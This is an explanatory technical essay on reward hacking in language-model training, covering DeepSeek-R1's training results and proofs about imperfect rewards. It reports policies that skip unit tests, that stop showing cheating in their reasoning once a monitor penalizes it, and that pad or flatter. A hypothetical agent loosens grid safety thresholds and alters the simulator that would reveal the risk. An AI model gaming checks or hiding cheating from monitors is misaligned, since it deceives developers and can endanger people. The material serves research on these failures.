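Written checks fail when their designers miss something, such as an untested input, a forgotten file or a way to end the run early, whereas reward models fail because of mistaken labels or bad generalization from correct ones. Wang and colleagues argue that both kinds of failure have the same underlying cause, which is that reducing a complicated goal to a simple score gives very different behaviour the same score. A program that checks only the final answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess followed by an invented justification. In one of Yao and colleagues' chart examples, the policy earned a high reward for a correct answer supported by details that weren't in the chart.

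Faults in a written reward are easier to see, at least in principle. Anyone can work out before training that the scoring rules above favour refusal. Researchers can't do that with a reward model, so they had to build special pairs of answers to discover that some models overrated jargon. But the scoring rule is only part of a coding reward, which also depends on files, libraries and the software that runs the tests. OpenAI's researchers found the weaknesses in their coding reward after the policy had begun to exploit them. Once they knew what to look for, the two general exploits were easy to identify, because a program either skips the tests or it doesn't. Padding and flattery are harder to identify because they are matters of degree, and people disagree about how much is too much.

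A bug in a written reward is also easier to repair, because the exploit stops working as soon as a programmer fixes the code. With a reward model, developers have to collect new comparisons, retrain the model and hope that it generalizes as intended. The advantage of written rewards shrinks as exploits multiply, since a patch usually stops only one. Baker and colleagues say that developers' only general strategy for reducing reward hacking was to watch agents by hand, and that this is unlikely to scale. They also warn that fixing only the exploits a monitor can find might steer training towards ones it can't, though they had seen no evidence of this.

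The greatest weakness of written checks is how little they cover. Even within mathematics, DeepSeek left out proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. It did little reinforcement learning on larger software engineering tasks because the evaluations took too long. It also says that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. Even where a check exists, it doesn't measure qualities of the answer that are missing from its rule. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, but this did not lower its reward.

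DeepSeek fixed the mixed languages with another written reward, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. It also made the reasoning easier to read, which the benchmarks couldn't measure.

The results from successive stages of DeepSeek's training show the same limit more broadly. In the table, AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard are benchmarks in which GPT-4 compares answers to general requests, and IF-Eval measures whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

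| Stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, written rewards only | 77.9 | 1444 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| New start, fine-tuned on examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Then written rewards | 74.0 | 1687 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Then fine-tuned on more varied examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Then both kinds of reward (DeepSeek-R1) | 79.8 | 2029 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

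In the third row, training on written rewards raised the AIME score by 15 points, but it barely changed the IF-Eval score and lowered the ArenaHard score. The large gains on general requests came from the first round of fine-tuning on examples and from the last stage, which introduced the reward models. Training on mathematics and code evidently does little to teach a model what people want from an ordinary answer.

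The last row probably overstates the benefit of the learned rewards. That stage also introduced new kinds of request, so the gain can't all be credited to the reward models. DeepSeek also produced the comparisons for its helpfulness model with a prompt in ArenaHard's format, so the reward and the benchmark applied similar standards. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had the same weakness. Human votes on Chatbot Arena provide some independent support. A week after its release, DeepSeek-R1 shared first place in the ranking that corrects for style.

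### Using both kinds of reward

DeepSeek used written checks to score mathematics, code and logic problems, and a reward model for either helpfulness or safety to score general requests. The reward for consistent language applied to everything. Splitting the requests this way avoids having to decide how much an appealing style should make up for a wrong answer to an equation, as a single weighted total would require. But all the rewards still train one policy, so optimizing for one can weaken abilities learned from another, as the falling Codeforces results suggest.

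DeepSeek also tried to limit the shortcuts in its helpfulness model. The labels came from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, rather than from people. The model compared each pair of answers four times, with the two answers in random order, and the company kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. The preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths across the dataset, which should weaken the preference for long answers, though it didn't always do so in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. The reward model scored only the final answer, not the reasoning, to interfere less with how the policy solves problems. Labels from a language model are cheap, but as Wang and colleagues point out, they pass on that model's blind spots.

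Another way to combine them is to apply both to the same task, with a language model looking for cheating that a written check misses. Baker and colleagues tried this by lowering the reward whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in the policy's reasoning. With light optimization, the policy solved more tasks and cheated no more than before. With heavier optimization, it still cheated, though less often than a policy trained without the penalty, and almost none of this cheating showed up in its reasoning. This monitor read only the reasoning, so one that also read the code might have caught more.

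The unit tests and the monitor each had a gap, and training produced behaviour that passed both. The penalty also destroyed useful information, because the reasoning had been the best evidence of cheating before it was penalized. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers use such monitors to find problems but not put strong optimization pressure on the reasoning. Developers can then repair the tests, and the monitor stays informative.

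For tasks without a reliable check, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Early stopping of this kind was also the remedy that worked for reward models in earlier experiments, but it gives up any gains a longer run might have brought. *DeepSeek-R1* expresses hope for a more robust reward model for such tasks and calls scaling up reinforcement learning without one an open challenge.

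## What has been proved about optimizing an imperfect reward

An experiment in which a policy overoptimizes a reward doesn't show whether a somewhat better reward would have prevented this. Several mathematical results address that question. Most of them apply equally to written and learned rewards, because they depend only on how the proxy reward relates to the true one. Two others concern human judgments, so they are particularly relevant to learned rewards.

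### Unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxy rewards that are safe to optimize however training goes. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. Formally, a proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

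where $J$ is the average total reward, with later rewards discounted.

Two kinds of proxy pass this test trivially. A constant proxy gives all policies the same score, so no change of policy raises it, and an equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other proxy passes if a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities. The theorem covers every environment with finitely many states and actions, as long as the reward depends only on the current state and action.

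A proxy can fail even if it ranks all the individual answers correctly. In the three-answer example, the good, middling and poor answers had true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the reward model scores them in the right order, at 0.54, 0.36 and 0.30. A policy that always gives the middling answer has a proxy reward of 0.36 and a quality of 0.60. A policy that gives the good answer a third of the time and the poor one otherwise has a proxy reward of 0.38 and a quality of 0.57. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the quality.

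This is hard to avoid. If we rescale both rewards so that the good answer is worth 1 and the poor one 0, the middling answer is worth 0.4 under the true reward but only 0.25 under the proxy. Any mix of good and poor answers in which between 25% and 40% are good then scores higher than the middling answer on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Such mixes disappear only if the middling answer has the same rescaled value under both rewards, and then the proxy is the true reward in different units. With only two answers, any proxy that prefers the better answer is equivalent to the true reward, because there is no middling answer to misvalue.

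In larger environments, the average reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward $R(s,a)$ times the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. This sum is linear in the counts, just as the average above was linear in the shares of the three answers. Skalse and colleagues use this linearity to extend the result.

Restricting the policies can help, because for any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. For instance, if a policy must always give the same answer, it can't mix answers, and any proxy that ranks the answers in the right order is unhackable. But finding such a proxy still takes care. In the paper's example, a robot either cleans or skips each of three rooms, and its owner values them equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom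 is unhackable. A reward for cleaning the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

The theorem still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets allow small changes to a policy in every direction. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so its policy can also be changed slightly in every direction.

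Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The first half follows from the theorem, but the second half is too strong. With scores of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.30, exact optimization under a KL penalty would never lower quality. As the pressure $\eta = 1/\lambda$ rises, average quality changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb E[\text{true}] = \mathrm{Cov}(\text{proxy}, \text{true})$$

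where the covariance is taken over the current policy's answers. If both rewards put the answers in the same order, it can't be negative. The policy would simply move towards the good answer, even though the proxy is hackable.

The researchers say that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem does not show how often hacking happens, so they cite an experiment by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

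### Rare answers with enormous scores

Developers usually penalize a policy's KL divergence from the starting policy, which limits how far training can move it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether this penalty is enough to ensure good results. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. The answer depends on how quickly very large values of $X$ become rare.

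A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t>0$$

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then for any $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some policy has an average proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the starting policy below $\varepsilon$. The proof covers language models whose reward depends only on the finished text.

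The new policy can reach a high average error by occasionally giving an answer whose reward is far too high. Suppose it gives answers with an error above $t$ in a share $10/t$ of cases and otherwise behaves as before. Its average error is then at least 10, whatever $t$ is. The table compares the KL divergence for a heavy tail, with $P(X>t) = t^{-3}$, and a light one, with $P(X>t) = e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of answers above it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
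|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can shift toward larger and rarer errors while its KL divergence from the starting policy falls to almost zero. The divergence stays near 10 nats when the tail is light, because the larger errors are so much less likely under the starting policy.

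In the heavy-tailed case, if the true quality $V$ is itself light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero keeps its average near the starting value. The answers would be no better than before, even though the high proxy reward and tiny KL divergence would look like an excellent result to a developer. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although in their theorem the policy only fails to improve.

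Light-tailed error is harmless if it is also independent of quality. As in the three-answer example, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{U/\lambda}$, and

$$e^{U/\lambda} = e^{V/\lambda}\, e^{X/\lambda}$$

If quality $V$ and error $X$ are independent, the factor for the error doesn't affect the distribution of $V$. Quality is therefore the same as if the reward had been $V$ alone, with the same $\lambda$, although the error inflates the apparent gain, as in the regressional Goodhart effect. If quality has no upper bound, reducing $\lambda$ raises it without limit.

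To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models. They also scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chatbot with the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Samples of this size would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-trillion answer, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that used the best sequence they found for 1 percent of its answers would have had a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 in reward. Such a small gain for that much divergence is reassuring for developers, but a stronger search might find sequences that score higher.

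If errors are usually light-tailed, the theorem about heavy tails doesn't explain the declines that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence is the assumption that fails. They give an example in which the error is zero on average at every level of quality. Let $V$ follow a standard bell curve, and let the proxy be exact except when $V$ is between −1 and 1, where it adds noise with a variance of 4. Now keep only answers with a proxy reward above some high threshold. Almost all of them will be ordinary answers with lucky scores, because noise of this size reaches the threshold far more often than real quality does. As the threshold rises, their average quality approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but better answers within the noisy range still pass the threshold more easily.)

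In real reward models, error and quality depend on each other much more systematically than this. Padding and jargon raise the error and may also lower quality. Developers therefore can't count on the conditions that the reassuring theorem requires, and nobody has clearly found the tails that the alarming one describes in a reward model.

The alarming case is also easy to prevent when a bounded reward makes sense, such as a pass-or-fail check, which has no tail. But clipping a reward can introduce a new error if the true stakes are extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward were clipped.

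### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee that doesn't require the error to be independent or light-tailed. It starts from something developers can at least try to measure, the correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy. If $\Delta P$ and $\Delta T$ are the changes in average proxy and true reward, and $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_T$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the starting policy, then

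$$\frac{\Delta T}{\sigma_T} \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta P}{\sigma_P} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb E_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} - 1\right]$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ averages the ratio of the new probability to the old one, whereas KL divergence averages its logarithm.

For a single answer, the proof is short. Measured in standard deviations, the proxy is $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a leftover term uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average leftover by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so any gain in the proxy beyond $\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$ must come from the true reward.

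We can test the bound on the original three-answer example, where the reward model overrated the poor answer and $r$ was 0.82:

| | Change in proxy | χ² | Change in quality, lower bound | Change in quality, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | +0.072 | 0.67 | +0.058 | +0.075 |
| λ = 0.05 | +0.105 | 2.7 | +0.035 | +0.037 |
| λ = 0.02 | +0.172 | 35.9 | −0.300 | −0.272 |

The bound guarantees an improvement in the first two rows, but not once the poor answers dominate. It also accounts for rare answers with enormous scores. In the heavy-tailed example with $t = 10{,}000$, the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats, but $\chi^2$ is about a million.

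For agents that act over many steps, the theorem compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. This matters because small changes to individual actions can lead to states the starting policy never reached. In one of the paper's examples, a reward-hacking policy stops indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp, which human drivers rarely do. Laidlaw and colleagues report that in four realistic settings, including RLHF, penalizing the chi-squared divergence between these frequencies reduced reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on actions.

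But the guarantee weakens quickly as a policy moves away. Because $\chi^2$ is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1$, a KL divergence of 10 nats, roughly where OpenAI's summaries started to get worse, means a $\chi^2$ of at least 22,000. With a correlation of 0.82, the proxy reward would have to rise by more than 85 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. Even a correlation of 0.99 would require a rise of 21 standard deviations. So at the amounts of optimization developers have often used, the theorem neither guarantees an improvement nor implies a decline.

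The correlation is also hard to measure. Suppose poor answers make up one in a million of the starting policy's output instead of one in fifty. A sample of 10,000 answers will almost certainly contain none, and since the reward model is right about the other two kinds, the measured correlation will be exactly 1. The bound would then imply that quality rises in step with the proxy however hard we optimize. This is false because the true correlation is very slightly below 1, and that small difference is multiplied by a huge $\chi^2$. And if the developers estimate $r$ from labels by misled evaluators, the estimate measures how well the reward model agrees with those evaluators.

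*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that the earlier method is also limited because it optimizes one fixed proxy. The new method instead trains the policy on the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation. This protects against a wider class of errors but still requires a value for $r$.

### How much information a safe reward needs

A reward could be safe under strong optimization if it contained enough information about what people want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a minimum for how much information it would need. They consider an agent that knows its environment well and chooses the policy with the highest average proxy reward. The reward depends only on outcomes, and its designers fix it before the agent learns about the environment.

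They call performance catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between two reference levels. The upper level is the best result a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or people's preferences. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. The lower level, $\bar V$, is the best result from expertly maximizing a reward that has nothing to do with people's preferences. A robot that did this might be dangerous because it is extremely capable, and could rearrange the world into something people would hate.

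The theorem is that if the agent's average true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then the proxy $\hat r$ must contain at least this much information about the true reward $r^*$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome, maximized over outcomes. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the KL divergence between coin flips with heads probabilities $p$ and $q$, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes an unrelated one.

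The factor $1/p_{\text{att}}$ appears because the designers don't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the reward has to put a safe outcome at the top of about a million possible lists. In the paper's simplest case, outcomes are either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), and the $\bar\sigma$ term drops out. If 1 percent of outcomes are safe and the threshold is 0.5, each list requires 2.3 bits, for a total of 2.3 million bits. A choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so getting this information from comparisons alone would take at least 2.3 million of them. OpenAI's contractors made about 65,000 comparisons for the summarization experiment.

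Aouad and colleagues describe this work as showing catastrophe "with high probability", but the theorem shows only that the expected result is below the threshold if a reward contains too little information. That could mean bad outcomes nearly every time or very bad ones occasionally.

The least plausible assumption is that true rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. This rules out generalization, which is the purpose of a reward model. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the bound, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The bound keeps its form, but $p_{\text{att}}$ becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a given group.

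They argue that this chance could still be one in millions or billions, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. That is plausible for small groups, but suppose one group contains every outcome in which a power grid stays up and nobody gets hurt. A capable agent can nearly always reach some outcome in that group, so $p_{\text{att}}$ is close to 1, and the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to two or three. The force of the theorem depends on whether people's preferences divide outcomes into a few broad groups or a vast number of tiny ones, which can't be settled mathematically. Whatever a reward model's base language model has learned about people's preferences also counts towards the total.

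Marklund and colleagues also prove that weaker optimization can be useful. However little information developers can supply, optimizing some proxy with some level of pressure will do better than an uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. This is consistent with the experiments, in which results improved before they got worse, but it doesn't show how to choose the proxy or the level of pressure.

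The theorem doesn't cover rewards that developers keep updating. The researchers consider updating them a promising remedy, but the usefulness of this remedy depends on whether people notice the fault in time. In the paper's example, a coding agent for an electricity company earns reward for reducing outages. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then alters the simulator that would have revealed the risk. An evaluator who noticed this could penalize it, but a blackout might happen first.

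A theorem also has to distinguish that blackout from a minor disappointment. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, observe that theoretical work often compares a policy with the best possible one, although a policy that falls short of the best can still be beneficial. They propose comparing it with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and with a course of events unrelated to what people want. If the first scores 100 and the second scores 0, a robot that breaks a vase might score 99.9, and an agent that undid most of what people have built would score near 0. Unhackability doesn't make this distinction because it counts any drop in true reward.

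### Preferences and errors of reasoning

These theorems take the true reward as given, but developers who learn a reward have only people's behaviour to go on. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone doesn't determine what someone wants. They treat behaviour $\pi$ as the product of a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the rule by which a person turns wants into choices:

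$$\pi = p(R)$$

An observer sees only the policy $\pi$, and for any reward $R$, some planner $p$ would produce $\pi$ from $R$. For example, the same losing moves in a chess game could come from a bad player who wanted to win, a brilliant player who wanted to lose, or someone who moved out of habit and wanted nothing.

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour doesn't solve the problem. We can measure the simplicity of a pair $(p, R)$ by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding a line that applies $p$ to $R$ turns this into a program for the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. But adding a line or two to that shortest program gives a pair in which the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they did. A realistic account of human goals and mistakes therefore can't be much simpler than this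 pair, and is probably more complicated.

In reward learning, the Bradley-Terry model serves as the planner. In the earlier example, where 60 percent of people prefer the worse of two answers because it makes a better impression, this planner scores the worse answer 0.41 higher. But the labels determine only the sum $\Delta r + b = 0.41$, where $\Delta r$ is how much better that answer really is and $b$ is the effect of the impression alone. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model assumes that $b = 0$, but $b = 1$ predicts the labels equally well and implies that the answer is worse by 0.59.

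The theorem allows for any planner, including absurd ones, but psychologists know a good deal about how people make mistakes. Wen and colleagues could measure their evaluators' errors with questions that had settled answers. So the result doesn't make learning preferences hopeless, but developers have to add assumptions or evidence about human error from outside the comparisons, and if those are wrong, the reward will be wrong too. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed that one response in ten is random.

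Comparisons can leave parts of the reward undetermined even when the planner is right. Liu and colleagues show this for a reward that is a weighted sum of features, where the labels can determine only the weights that affect differences between the compared answers. If every answer in the data is equally polite, the data can't determine the weight on politeness, and a policy may later produce a rude answer whose score is partly a guess.

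### One score for people who disagree

People can also give different labels because they want different things. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that fitting one Bradley-Terry score to such labels amounts to holding an election by Borda count. This voting rule gives an answer credit for every rival that each person ranks below it. Expressed as shares of people, the count is

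$$B(a) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The result assumes that labellers compare every pair of answers equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero then gives, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_{b\neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}} = \sum_{b\neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count, and the left-hand side is larger for answers with higher scores. The scores therefore rank the answers by Borda count.

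Suppose 100 people rank a blunt, a balanced and a vague answer to a question about a quarrel with a landlord. Sixty rank the blunt answer first, then the balanced one, then the vague one. The other forty rank the balanced answer first, then the vague one, then the blunt one.

| | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to balanced | Preferred to vague | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
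| Blunt | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| Balanced | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| Vague | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

The reward model gives the balanced answer the highest score, although 60 percent of people prefer the blunt one to both alternatives. It predicts that 58 percent would choose the balanced answer over the blunt one, but the true figure is 40 percent. More labels from the same people would not correct this error.

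The result also depends on which answers people compare. Without the vague answer, the blunt one would have come out ahead by 0.41, so including an answer that nobody ranks first reversed the order of the other two. Developers can therefore affect the learned preference through their choice of which models supply the answers, without changing anyone's opinion.

The balanced answer may be the right winner. Suppose the majority, 60% of people, value the blunt answer at 10 and the balanced one at 9, while the minority value them at 0 and 10. The balanced answer then has the higher average, 9.4 against 6. But if the majority value them at 10 and 1 and the minority at 8 and 10, the blunt answer has the higher average, 9.2 against 4.6. Each group's ranking is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the comparisons which answer has the higher average.

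Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes differences between people and differences in the instructions they were given, such as judging helpfulness in one batch and harmlessness in another. They propose that the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range would show that an answer is contentious, but the developers would still have to decide how much each person's judgment should count.
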